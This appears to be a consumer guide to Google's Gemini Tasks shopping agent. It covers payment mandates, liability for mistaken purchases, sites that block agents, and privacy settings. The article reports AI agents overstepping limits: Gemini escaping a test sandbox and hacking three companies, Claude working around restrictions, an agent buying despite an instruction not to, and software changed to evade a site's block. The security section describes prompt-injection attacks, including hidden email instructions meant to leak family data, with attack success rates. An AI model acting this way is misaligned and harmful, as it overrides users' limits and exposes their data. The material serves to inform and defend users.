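If the user is away, Gemini or another agent can work from open mandates. AP2's documentation gives the example of buying shoes once they fall below $100. The agent restates the request as it has interpreted it, the user approves the conditions with a fingerprint or a similar check, and the agent later closes the mandates itself. It must present both the open and closed versions so the shop can compare the basket with the conditions. A shop that isn't sure it can meet the request can require the user to return.

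Under version 0.2, the agent must not reuse an open mandate unless it gets a signed rejection for the first attempt. Without this rule, an agent could buy the same shoes from three shops. The protocol also recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. For repeated purchases, it has separate limits for each payment and for the total budget. Google doesn't make clear which of these its cap for Tasks applies to.

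The weakest point comes before any of the signatures, when the agent works out what the user wants and writes the mandate. The protocol doesn't specify how the agent should interpret the request. Suppose a user asks for "a charger for my laptop" and Gemini picks one for the wrong model. If the user glances at the screen and approves it, the records will accurately show that the user approved the purchase, even though the charger is wrong.

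The protocol lets users sign the mandate with their own key, or lets the company behind the agent sign for them. A record with Google's signature may satisfy a shop, but it would be less convincing in a dispute between the user and Google over what the user approved.

### How much of AP2 Tasks uses

Google has confirmed that purchases in Tasks use AP2 and tokens, that users can set a cap, and that receipts go to Wallet. It has also said that Gemini should pause before buying. Neither Newsroom America nor AlternativeTo reports which version of the protocol Tasks uses, who signs the mandates, or whether users can get copies of them.

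They also don't report that Tasks makes purchases while the user is away. Version 0.2 allows this, but the pause before Buy suggests that Google is starting with purchases the user approves at the time. If a user asks Gemini to buy shoes when the price drops below $100, Gemini will probably ask for approval before ordering them.

Another reason to doubt that Tasks creates the full set of records is that an ordinary shop website can't sign the basket or check the checkout mandate, both of which are the shop's job under AP2. According to AP2's documentation, a normal web checkout can often replace these steps when the user approves the final basket. So a purchase from a small shop may produce a payment record and an ordinary order confirmation, but no signed basket. In a dispute with that shop, the user would have little more evidence than after any other online purchase.

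### Who pays for a mistake

The answer depends on what went wrong and whether the user paid by credit or debit card. The table gives the likely result under US law and normal card rules.

| What went wrong | First step | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini chose the wrong item and the user approved it | Return it to the shop | The user, for any costs the shop doesn't refund |
| The shop sent the wrong item, or nothing | Contact the shop, then the card issuer | The shop |
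| The shop charged more than the user approved | The same | The shop |
| Gemini bought without permission or went over the cap | Contact the shop, the card issuer and Google | Unsettled |
| A fake shop deceived Gemini and sent nothing | Contact the card issuer | The fake shop or its payment company, if the dispute succeeds |
| A thief used the token | Contact the card issuer | The bank or the shop |

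If Gemini buys the wrong item, no general federal law lets the user return it just because they don't want it. Google tells users of "Buy for me" to contact the merchant about wrong items, returns and late deliveries, and Tasks users will probably get the same advice. Woodward admits that Gemini still makes some mistakes, but Newsroom America reports no promise from Google to repay people for them. The "purchase protections" that users keep come from their particular card. They may cover theft or accidental damage, but many cards don't cover a change of mind.

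Credit cards offer the best protection when goods don't arrive as agreed or the charge is for the wrong amount. The Fair Credit Billing Act lets the user dispute the charge and withhold the disputed amount while the card issuer investigates. The issuer must receive the dispute in writing within 60 days of sending the first statement that shows the charge. The federal rules for debit cards don't cover most complaints about goods, so debit card users rely more on the card network's chargeback rules, which let a bank take the money back from the shop.

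The hardest case is a purchase Gemini makes without permission, because liability depends on authority. A credit card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use, and Visa and Mastercard normally reduce that to zero. But the law counts a charge as unauthorized only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. Someone who connects a card to Gemini has given it some authority, and a bank could argue that the shop had every reason to believe the order was genuine.

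The official commentary on the debit card rules is stricter. If a consumer gives someone access to an account and that person makes transactions the consumer didn't allow, the consumer is fully liable until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's transactions. The commentary's examples are a family member and a coworker, and it's unclear whether a court would treat an AI agent, or Google as its operator, the same way. Federal law on electronic contracts doesn't easily release the user from a purchase either, since it recognizes contracts made by software if the software's action is legally attributable to the user.

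Legal action over the $43.78 charger would hardly be worth the trouble. If the user approved the total, they agreed to pay it despite the cap. If Gemini bought the charger without asking, the user could dispute the charge, but returning it would probably be quicker. Federal law also lets credit card holders raise some complaints about a shop's goods against the card issuer, but generally only for purchases above $50, so the charger wouldn't qualify.

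**Deception.** If a fake shop fools Gemini and the user approves the order, the bank will probably treat the payment as the user's own, though a credit card holder can still dispute it because nothing arrived. If a thief steals the token and uses it directly, the charge is clearly unauthorized, but how much a debit card holder can lose depends on how quickly they report it. The law limits the loss to $50 if they report within two business days of learning that the card was lost or stolen, and to $500 after that. If they don't report the charge within 60 days of the statement, they can lose everything taken after those 60 days.

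A credit card is a better choice than a debit card for purchases by an agent, because a debit charge takes money out of the user's bank account before they can dispute it.

### Advocates' concerns and the networks' replies

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives an example of why disputes could be difficult. Aashis Luitel, a researcher, imagines someone who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop has a record of an order from the customer's account, the agent company has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records are accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

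A permission the user gave weeks earlier can cause this. If the user is still signed in to the shop, the shop sees a valid customer and accepts the order, but only the agent's company has the instruction not to buy. Luitel wants each order to include the task's limits, so that the shop and the payment service can check them before anyone pays.

AP2 does much of this where every company uses it. A shop that required a mandate would refuse the shirt order, because no mandate would exist. AP2 doesn't help if the agent presses Buy on a website that has saved the customer's card. A user worried about this can remove saved cards from shops they let Gemini visit.

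The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer finance nonprofit, has argued for years that federal law does too little for people tricked into paying scammers. It wasn't writing about Gemini, but agents could make this problem worse. A scammer could fool the agent instead of the person, and the bank might still treat the payment as authorized.

The card networks have responded mostly with technical measures. Visa points to tokens and user-set limits, and Mastercard developed a standard with Google called Verifiable Intent, which creates a tamper-proof log of the actions a user authorized. These measures should prevent some bad purchases and make others easier to prove, but they don't establish who pays for them. AP2's documentation leaves liability to the payment networks and says the details of resolving disputes are out of scope. A clear rule that users don't pay for an agent's unauthorized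 purchases would do more for consumers than another log, though banks and shops would then want to know whether they or Google would cover the cost.

In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would generally require agents like these to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to find or develop ways to verify that a user authorized an agent. Luitel objects that the bill doesn't expressly require records that connect the agent, the shop and the payment service. The bill will expire in early January 2027 if the current Congress doesn't pass it, though Warner could introduce it again.

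### What the Universal Commerce Protocol would add

Google says it will next add the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) to Gemini. Google developed this open standard with Shopify, whose software runs many online shops. UCP covers all of the checkout except permission to pay, which AP2 covers.

Stripe's *Machine payments and the protocols behind agentic commerce* compares UCP with what a shopper does on a website between choosing a product and clicking Buy. With UCP, Gemini can skip the website and send the shop's computer a request for the charger. The shop's computer replies with a basket, shipping choices and a price in a standard form, and the two exchange messages until the order is ready for payment. The shop keeps its own checkout system and remains the seller.

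AlternativeTo reports that this should make checkout faster. Like a connector, it should also prevent some browsing errors. The shop could send the $34.99, the $2.80 and the $5.99 as separate figures, so the total would be easy to compare with a cap. The shop could also supply the signed basket that AP2 needs, which an ordinary website doesn't provide.

The AP2 project already tells merchants to use UCP if they want customers to buy directly in Gemini or AI Mode, and to add AP2 for purchases made when the user is absent. Gemini's chat mode already has a Buy button, so Google's promise to add UCP "next" probably refers to Tasks. Google has told shops they can keep their existing Google Pay systems and payment companies, which should help adoption. Gemini will still have to use a browser to buy from shops that don't adopt UCP, and those shops may block it.

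When Google announced UCP in January 2026, Lindsay Owens, who runs the economic policy group Groundwork Collaborative, warned that its support for "personalized upselling" could let shops use what people tell a chatbot to charge them more. Google replied that it forbids merchants from showing higher prices on Google than on their own sites, and that upselling means offering a more expensive product, not raising the price of the same one.

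Google's rule would not stop a shop from suggesting a $60 charger to someone who asked for a $35 one. A cap helps, and so does a request that names the wattage and rules out extras. To check for the problem Owens described, the user can compare the price Gemini found with the price on the shop's website, opened in a private browser window, before approving the purchase.

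## Which websites let the agent finish

Gemini can open most websites that a person can, but it can't finish the task on some of them. Often the site only needs something from the user, such as a code from their phone. Other companies don't want AI agents at all, most famously Amazon and United Airlines. Amazon blocked Meta's assistant and United didn't name a company, but both companies' rules are broad enough to cover Gemini.

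### What a site can tell about its visitor

Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that a browser agent uses the same links, buttons and forms as a person, so a site doesn't have to build anything special for it. This also makes the agent hard to recognize. With each page request, the site receives the visitor's internet address, any cookies it set earlier, and a user-agent string, a short label that names the browser. Scripts on the page can also record the visitor's typing speed and pointer movements.

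Gemini's two browsers look different to websites. Requests from the user's own Chrome come from the home connection with the user's cookies, so they look much like the user's own. Requests from the remote browser come from one of Google's computers, perhaps in another state. Fraud filters tend to flag these because few people shop from a data center. An errand that fails in the remote browser may therefore work in the user's Chrome.

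### Where an errand can stop

The table shows the usual stopping points, though the details vary from site to site.

| Stopping point | What the user is likely to notice | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Gemini asks to use a saved password, or asks the user to take over | Approve, or sign in and return control |
| Identity check | A code arrives by text, or the site wants a fingerprint | Complete the check in person |
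| Test for bots | A picture puzzle, or a page that never finishes loading | Solve the puzzle, if the site allows agents |
| Terms of use | Often nothing, sometimes a pop-up that refuses the agent | Do the errand by hand or use another site |
| Checkout | A full basket, but no order | Check the total and press Buy |

A block is hardest to spot when the site doesn't display a notice. A site that flags the agent as a possible bot may return an error or an empty results page, and Gemini could then report that a product is out of stock. Users can quickly check by opening the same page in an ordinary browser window. If the product appears there, the site may be blocking the agent.

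Some shops object only to an agent completing the purchase. MediaPost reported that Shopify added a rule to the sites it hosts that bans "buy-for-me" agents and any automated process that completes a payment "without a final human review step". Gemini's pause before Buy seems to meet the review requirement, but a strict reading of the ban on buy-for-me agents could still exclude it. Shopify later developed the Universal Commerce Protocol with Google, so it evidently accepts agents that use that protocol. According to Practical Ecommerce, eBay also bans buy-for-me agents unless it has approved them in advance.

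A full basket with no order can also be an ordinary hand-back, on a site that has no objection to agents.

### Signing in with a saved password

Gemini can sign in to many websites, as it did for Woodward's electric bill, if the user has saved the password in Google Password Manager, which is part of Chrome and Android.

Once the user agrees, the password manager finds the entry that matches the site's address and fills in the form. Google said in December 2025 that the model behind agents in Chrome has no direct access to stored passwords. If Tasks works the same way, Gemini can start the sign-in without reading the password.

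A saved password won't always be enough, because it may be out of date or the site may also require a code from the user's phone. Passkeys, which replace a password with a fingerprint or face check on the user's device, should also make the agent hand the task back to the user. Anyone who plans to leave a task running can first check the saved password by signing in with it themselves. This takes a minute, and repeated attempts with an old password can lock the account.

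### Amazon's block on Muse

Meta launched Muse, its personal AI agent, in September 2026. Amazon began blocking it within days, on the evening of September 20 (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Customers who sent Muse to Amazon's store got a pop-up about "an unauthorized AI agent" and a breach of the company's Conditions of Use.

Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta had declined. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, lists Amazon's complaints:

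- Meta never told Amazon that Muse would visit the store.
- Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing.
- It appears to capture and store customers' login details.
- It collects account data and bypasses Amazon's personalized shopping pages.

Meta had already said that passwords and payment methods stay in secure storage, where Muse can't see them. Both companies could be right, because Meta can store a password that the model never reads. Amazon would then be objecting to Meta holding the password at all.

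Amazon's terms apply to Gemini, although the block on Muse does not. According to ConductAtlas, which keeps copies of companies' terms, an agent must put "Agent/" and its name in the user-agent string of every request. It must not imitate human typing, solve CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that sites use to exclude bots), or get around a block. The rule against getting around a block would rule out switching to another browser after a refusal.

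There is also some evidence that Amazon wants to keep Google's agents out:

- In August 2025 Amazon added Google to the companies whose bots it bars in its robots.txt file, which tells automated visitors what they may open (Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025)). Bots can ignore the file, and the analyst who spotted the change thought Amazon was trying to prevent AI training, so it says little about shopping.
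- A tester in TechRadar's *I tried to get ChatGPT Agent (and Gemini) to shop on Amazon* couldn't get either assistant to do so, though ChatGPT Agent had no trouble with the same dog treats at PetSmart. The test predates Spark.
- TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon is working to block agents from Google and OpenAI, but gives no source for this.

This is enough reason not to rely on Gemini for an Amazon order, although none of it is a test of Tasks. Gemini can still find the right charger for a laptop, and the user can then buy it on Amazon themselves.

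### United's ban

On November 11, six days before Google made Tasks free, United Airlines announced a ban on "unauthorized, third-party personal AI agents or assistants" on its website and app (*United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents*, 2026). The ban also covers travel agencies and sites that combine fares from many airlines, so sending Gemini to a booking site wouldn't avoid it.

Gemini fits that description unless United has authorized it, and the statement doesn't name or exempt any company. Steele mentions United and Amazon as possible obstacles for Tasks but doesn't report that either has stopped it. A traveler can reasonably use Gemini to compare flights in Google Flights, then book and check in with United themselves.

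The airline gives several reasons. Sharing a login can expose personal information, and an agent might buy the wrong ticket, change a booking or spend the customer's miles. United also says automated actions could break federal rules. At check-in, for example, a person has to confirm that their bags contain no banned substances such as explosives.

The check-in example is convincing because Gemini can't know what is in a suitcase. But it only supports handing that one step back to the passenger, and it has no bearing on seat selection. In *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, Schlappig (2026) warns that the ban's broad wording could also affect tools that search for flights travelers can book with miles.

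### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop for the user. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Perplexity had once agreed to keep its agents off Amazon, then sent them back when it released Comet. Amazon told Perplexity that its agents weren't welcome, but Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant (Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder*, 2026). Amazon also alleges that when it blocked Comet by its technical "fingerprint", Perplexity updated the software to evade the block (IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*).

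Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It argued that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) helped Amazon. In that case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform could revoke another company's access even if users had shared their passwords with that company (Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026)).

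Perplexity replied that the customers, not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon, with Comet as their tool.

On March 9, 2026, the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity from using its agents in customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold about a week later, before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

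On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Its central reasoning was that Comet's assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the user is the one who accesses Amazon (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminals for using agents.

Amazon had asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On September 10, 2026, the court rejected Amazon's latest request and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.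 Constantin writes that the new complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law.

Perplexity has won on the injunction, but the case isn't over. The August ruling doesn't require Amazon to admit agents. The judges limited it to "access" under the hacking laws and noted that Amazon can still regulate its store through its terms of service, so Amazon could block Muse six weeks later without defying the court.

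### What the ruling means for Gemini

The ruling may protect Google less than it protects Perplexity. Perplexity's Comet runs on the user's computer. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site, according to the court's description in *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). The user's computer then contacts Amazon.

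Gemini works in a similar way when it uses the customer's own Chrome. But in the remote browser, one of Google's computers contacts the shop's website, so a judge could more easily conclude that Google was accessing it. Google could still argue that the customer gave the order and the remote browser is only a tool. The Ninth Circuit didn't decide that question.

The ruling also led Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, to ask whether Amazon could bring claims against users if Perplexity isn't responsible. A lawsuit over one order of dog treats seems very unlikely. Amazon seems more likely to restrict the customer's account, and losing an account with years of orders and e-books would hurt the customer far more than using an agent would help.

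### Why sites refuse, and the case for letting agents in

Amazon and United both cite security and privacy. Their concerns are reasonable, because a thief with a stolen password can also use an agent, and a site may be unable to tell it from the customer's. Agents can also raise a shop's computing costs, since one could open fifty pages without buying anything, whereas a person might look at five chargers before buying one.

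There are also commercial reasons to block agents. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about a tenth of its revenue, according to TechSpot. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product makes those ads less valuable. Amazon also says it has to filter out AI traffic before it charges advertisers (eMarketer's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*).

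Airlines worry about losing customers' loyalty and control over prices and extras. Aviation Week's *AI Airline Retailing Friend or Foe* describes hotels as a warning, because many gave online travel agencies too much power decades ago. If an airline lets Gemini handle bookings, travelers could likewise come to see themselves as Google's customers.

The opposing argument is that customers should be free to choose who or what helps them. Someone who dislikes shopping can already ask a relative to log in and order for them, and a blind customer may use software that reads the page aloud and presses its buttons. The EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court, argues that users, not Perplexity, operate the assistant. Judge Milan Smith wrote for the Ninth Circuit that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

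Amazon's own conduct weakens its argument that agents should respect a shop's wishes. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon's AI agents spark backlash from retailers* (January 2026) reported that Amazon had listed products from dozens of other retailers without their consent. For some of these products, an Amazon agent would place the customer's order on the retailer's site.

Goldman sees no easy answer. If every site can make its preferences legally binding, people will have to check the terms before using an agent for ordinary chores. But sites need to keep out hostile bots, though Goldman expects them to claim more power than that requires. Security concerns seem a better reason to make agents identify themselves than to ban them. For example, a shop that can recognize an agent can ask the customer to confirm a large order.

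### How an agent can identify itself

An agent can identify itself in several ways, and some are much harder to fake than others.

| Method | What the site checks | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | The label that arrives with each request | Any program can copy it |
| Internet address | Whether the request comes from an address the agent's operator has published | Doesn't work for an agent in the user's own browser |
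| Digital signature | A code made with the operator's secret key, which the site checks with a public key | The site needs software that can check it |

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for the third method. The agent signs its requests, and the site looks up the operator's public key to confirm who sent them. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on the same idea. A signature can prove that a request came from Google's agent, but not that a particular customer approved the purchase. AP2 covers the customer's approval with separate signed records.

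Google's documentation for website owners lists a label called Google-Agent for agents that run on Google's computers and act at a user's request. That description fits the remote browser in Tasks, but not an agent working in the customer's own Chrome. The documentation also describes an experiment with Web Bot Auth.

Many small shops leave bot filtering to a security provider such as Cloudflare or Akamai. If one of these providers recognizes Google's signature, thousands of shops could admit Gemini without changing anything. The owner of a small pet store may never have decided to block agents and might welcome the sale.

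Large companies are more likely to decide for themselves whether to admit agents, and identifying itself could even reduce Gemini's access to their sites. Perplexity had an obvious reason to refuse a label that would have let Amazon block Comet. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves but don't guarantee them access.

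## Protecting mail, passwords and money from mistakes and attacks

A website that allows Gemini access can also mislead it, as can an email or a shared file. Google has added several defences to Tasks but warns that they don't guarantee protection. The best published attack tests used earlier Gemini models without those defences, so they give only a rough idea of how safe Tasks is. Users can limit the damage, mainly by connecting fewer apps and checking each important step before approving it.

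### Why the combination is risky

In many errands, Gemini reads text written by strangers, sees private data and acts on the outside world. When an agent can do all three in the same session, a stranger's text can make it send private data out of the account. The agent would have little to leak if it couldn't see private data, and no way to pass the data on if it couldn't send anything. *Gemini Agent Security Risks*, by the security firm Adversa AI, calls the combination the "lethal trifecta".

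The usual attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in a web page, email or file to make an AI system follow the attacker's instructions. It can work because a language model receives both the user's request and this outside content as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell instructions from information.

Suppose a parent asks Gemini to collect dates from school emails, and one message, from a stranger, contains hidden instructions for AI assistants to send family details to an outside address. Even if Gemini obeys them, the dates may still appear in the calendar as expected, so the parent would have no reason to look further.

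Google says an injected instruction could, for example, make the agent post private information from emails on a public website, or run a command that installs malicious software and keeps leaking data.

### Google's defences

Newsroom America reports that Google gives each account its own virtual machine, a software-made computer that runs inside a larger one. Each is isolated at the hardware level and never shared with other users. This should stop one person's task from reading another's files, and it keeps malicious code that runs there off the user's own laptop. But it can't protect data that Gemini has permission to use. If Gemini can read the user's Gmail, an injected instruction may reach the same mail without breaking out of the virtual machine.

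The machine may also keep things between tasks. In May, the programmer Simon Willison looked for Spark's defences against prompt injection, and the best description he found was a Google post for business customers. In it, Google promised a fresh, temporary machine for every task. In November, Google promised one for every account. If Google means this literally, the protection is weaker, because something harmful left behind by one task could affect the next. The two statements may describe different versions of the product. Still, Google confirms on its help page that files on the remote computer carry over to later sessions, as sign-in cookies do.

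**Filters for injected instructions.** In June 2025 Google described separate machine-learning models that scan for malicious instructions, and training that makes Gemini itself more resistant to them. A filter can catch a crude attack before Gemini acts on it, but it must not block the many harmless instructions on ordinary pages, such as "enter your postcode".

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, measured how hard that is. The team, from the AI company Perplexity and two universities, built 38,675 pairs of web pages that differ only in whether they contain an injection. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught about 98 percent of the attacks, but it also wrongly flagged roughly one in five harmless pages. A much smaller model that the team trained for the job caught about as many attacks and wrongly flagged only 1.35 percent of harmless pages in HTML, the code behind a web page. Google's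 filters are also specialized, so they may perform more like the smaller model, but the study didn't test them.

A model that can detect an attack may still follow it. In about three quarters of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model had flagged that injection in a separate test. This is a good reason to run a filter as a separate step instead of relying on the agent to notice attacks.

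**Safe Browsing** is Google's service for warning people about dangerous sites, including fake login pages and sites that spread malware. It can keep Gemini away from sites Google already knows are dangerous, but it helps less with a new fake shop or a malicious comment on an honest shop's page. Google also restricts Gemini's browsing to sites and actions relevant to the task, which should make it harder to send data to an unrelated address.

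Gemini asks for approval before critical steps, such as sending a message or buying something. These requests are probably the most useful defence, because they can work even after an attack has fooled the model. But the user has to read them properly. "Send this reply?" looks routine, and the user may easily miss an extra recipient added by an attacker.

Approval also leaves a gap in browsing, because the single confirmation at the start of a task can let the agent share a lot of information with websites without asking the user again.

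Google's red teams, specialists who attack the company's own products, regularly test the virtual machine. Google also automates attacks on Gemini. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes one method in which an attacking model proposes an injection, receives a score for how close it came to succeeding, and tries again. The finished injection has to extract sensitive information from conversations the attacking model has never seen. Such tests find some weaknesses before criminals do, but not all of them. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

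### How often attacks on Gemini succeed

Google has published more about its defences than about how often they currently work. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) reported that simple defences worked against basic attacks but were less effective against adaptive ones, which the attacker keeps changing until one succeeds. According to VentureBeat, the documentation for Gemini 3 claims "increased resistance to prompt injections" but gives no absolute rate. Outside tests give a better idea of how often attacks succeed.

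*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The agents handled email and other tools, wrote code, or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one case, a fake marketing email made the agent mark an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary of the user's emails.

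Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst of the 13 models. The contestants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. These are unusual advantages, so the paper treats the rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the paper and nobody from Google did, but the contestants didn't know which model they were attacking, which makes bias against Gemini less likely.

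Chen and colleagues used more recent models and more realistic material. They collected most of their injections from live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 1,024 tasks and first tried each injection in its original form. If it failed, they used other AI models to analyze the failure and rewrite the injection, for up to 64 attempts in all.

| Test | Model | What the rate counts | Attacks that succeeded |
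|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, all scenarios | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Every attempt | 8.5% |
| Competition, operating a screen | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Every attempt | 16.2% |
| Rerun of 2,679 attacks that had worked on some model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Each attack once | 45% |
| The same rerun | Gemini 3 Pro | Each attack once | 16% |
| Chen and colleagues, injections as found | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Each task, one attempt | 2.93% |
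| Chen and colleagues, injections rewritten | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Each task, up to 64 attempts | 92.87% |

The 8.5 and 92.87 percent figures don't show that Gemini got worse, because the competition counted every failed attack, while the later study counted a task as lost if any of 64 attacks worked. The fairest comparison between generations is Dziemian and colleagues' rerun, in which Gemini 3 Pro did much better than its predecessor.

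For an ordinary user, the 2.93 percent figure is closer to the risk from an attack left on a website for any agent that visits, and it applies only to pages that contain such an attack. The 92.87 percent figure is closer to the risk from a determined attacker, who could practise on a free Tasks account but would still have to guess which apps the victim had connected. The rewritten attacks succeeded somewhat less often when they had to change something, such as a file or a message, instead of only corrupting Gemini's answer, but they still worked on 83.51 percent of those tasks.

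The same procedure also succeeded against other models, on 30.66 percent of tasks for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 65.23 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Repeated attempts also raised the success rate in an earlier benchmark. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the rate against Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4.7 percent with one attempt to 63 percent with a hundred. Rates for rivals, including Gemini 3 Pro, were as high as 92 percent.

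These tests reveal little about the defences around the model, which can greatly reduce the success of attacks. VentureBeat compared the companies' disclosures in spring 2026 and found that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent worked 31.5 percent of the time without safeguards and 0.5 percent with them. Google published no comparable pair of figures. If its safeguards are about as good, Tasks could be far safer than the table suggests, but users shouldn't assume they are. The table also doesn't include Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

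### Flaws found elsewhere in Gemini

Researchers have broken into several other parts of Gemini. The weaknesses described below involve the same kinds of data that Spark and Tasks use, although none of the reports is about either product.

- **Browsing, 2025.** The security company Tenable found that a malicious page could make Gemini leak the user's location and saved details such as their name and job title. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* dates its report to Google to April 16. Google paid a reward in June and has since fixed the leak.
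- **Calendar, January 2026.** Researchers at Miggo hid instructions in a calendar invitation. Gemini then created a new event containing summaries of private meetings, which the attacker could read in some company setups. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the text got past Google's defences because it looked plausible by itself. Google fixed this too.
- **Notifications, June 2026.** The security company SafeBreach showed that malicious notifications from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack could take control of Gemini on Android, as described by Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications*.

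The calendar case is the most relevant to Tasks. Almost anyone with an email address can send an invitation, and users want Gemini to create events. A filter that checks only the text may not flag the invitation.

Adversa AI describes another weakness, in which a link in Gemini's answer can send private data to an outside site when the user clicks it. Google had acknowledged this weakness but not fixed it at the time. It is therefore safer not to click an unexpected link at the end of a task, even in Gemini's own reply.

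### Mistakes with no attacker

Gemini can also do harm by mistake, without reading any malicious text. It might email the wrong Ana, or interpret "clear out old receipts" more broadly than the user meant. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* warns that Gemini can make purchases or share data with third parties "unexpectedly". Injection filters and Safe Browsing don't prevent these mistakes, because they look for malicious content. Narrow permissions and approvals help against both mistakes and attacks.

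In a more serious case, which came to light in September 2026, Google confirmed that Gemini had reached the internet and hacked into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May (Schoon, 2026, *Google confirms Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test months ago*). *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* (Geller, 2026) traces the incident to defects in the testing environment, which had also caused trouble for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The incident shows that an isolated machine may not contain a model if it is set up badly. It doesn't suggest that Tasks will hack into companies, because booking a table is a very different job from a hacking test.

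Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes cases closer to everyday errands. The company's model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. An agent's persistence is useful, but it can lead the agent to work around limits the user cares about. It therefore helps to state those limits and also to remove the agent's access to anything they cover.

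### What Google keeps, and who may read it

The privacy notice covers the tasks people give Gemini, the steps it takes, information from connected apps, and data from the remote browser, including screen captures and sign-in cookies. The storage periods differ:

| Data | How long Google keeps it | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini activity | 18 months by default | Choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit, or delete it by hand |
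| Chats that human reviewers have seen | Up to three years | Deleting the activity doesn't remove them |
| Remote browser sign-ins and remote computer files | For later sessions, though Google may delete browser data sooner | Delete them in the task settings |
| Purchase records in Google Wallet | Under Wallet's own rules | Manage them in Wallet |

People review some of this material to improve Google's services and investigate abuse. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but an email quoted in a chat may still contain a name and address.

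Google also uses Gemini data to improve its AI models. Users can normally prevent this by turning off Keep Activity. Google then stores new chats for 72 hours and doesn't train on them unless the user sends feedback. But the task mode requires Keep Activity, so anyone who uses the agent has to accept that Google may review their data and train on it. People who handle confidential information for clients may reasonably decide against using the free version for this reason. Google says it doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads.

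Gemini saves information it takes from connected apps, and Google may use it to improve the service. A Gmail message that Gemini reads for a task can become part of the saved record, but connecting Gmail doesn't mean Google trains on the whole mailbox. An outside company such as Instacart handles the information it receives under its own policy, so deleting the Gemini activity doesn't delete that company's copy.

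Google's Gemini Apps Privacy Hub covers business calls under a separate heading, "Agentic calling". The 18-month setting applies to Gemini activity and may not cover call recordings, so it is worth reading that section before the first call to check how long recordings are kept.

### Settings to choose before a first task

This order starts with what Gemini can see and then moves on to what it can do.

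1. **Set auto-delete to three months.** In Gemini Apps activity, change the period from the default of 18 months. Keep Activity has to stay on, but old errands don't need to remain in the account for a year and a half.
2. **Disconnect every app the errand doesn't need.** An injected instruction can't use a connector to read mail if Gmail isn't connected. For a task that only compares chargers, Gemini doesn't need Workspace at all.
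3. **Turn off browsing in the user's own Chrome.** The switch is under Settings, then "AI innovations", then "Gemini in Chrome". That browser may be signed in to a bank, and the remote one won't be at first. More hand-backs are a fair price for the first few weeks.
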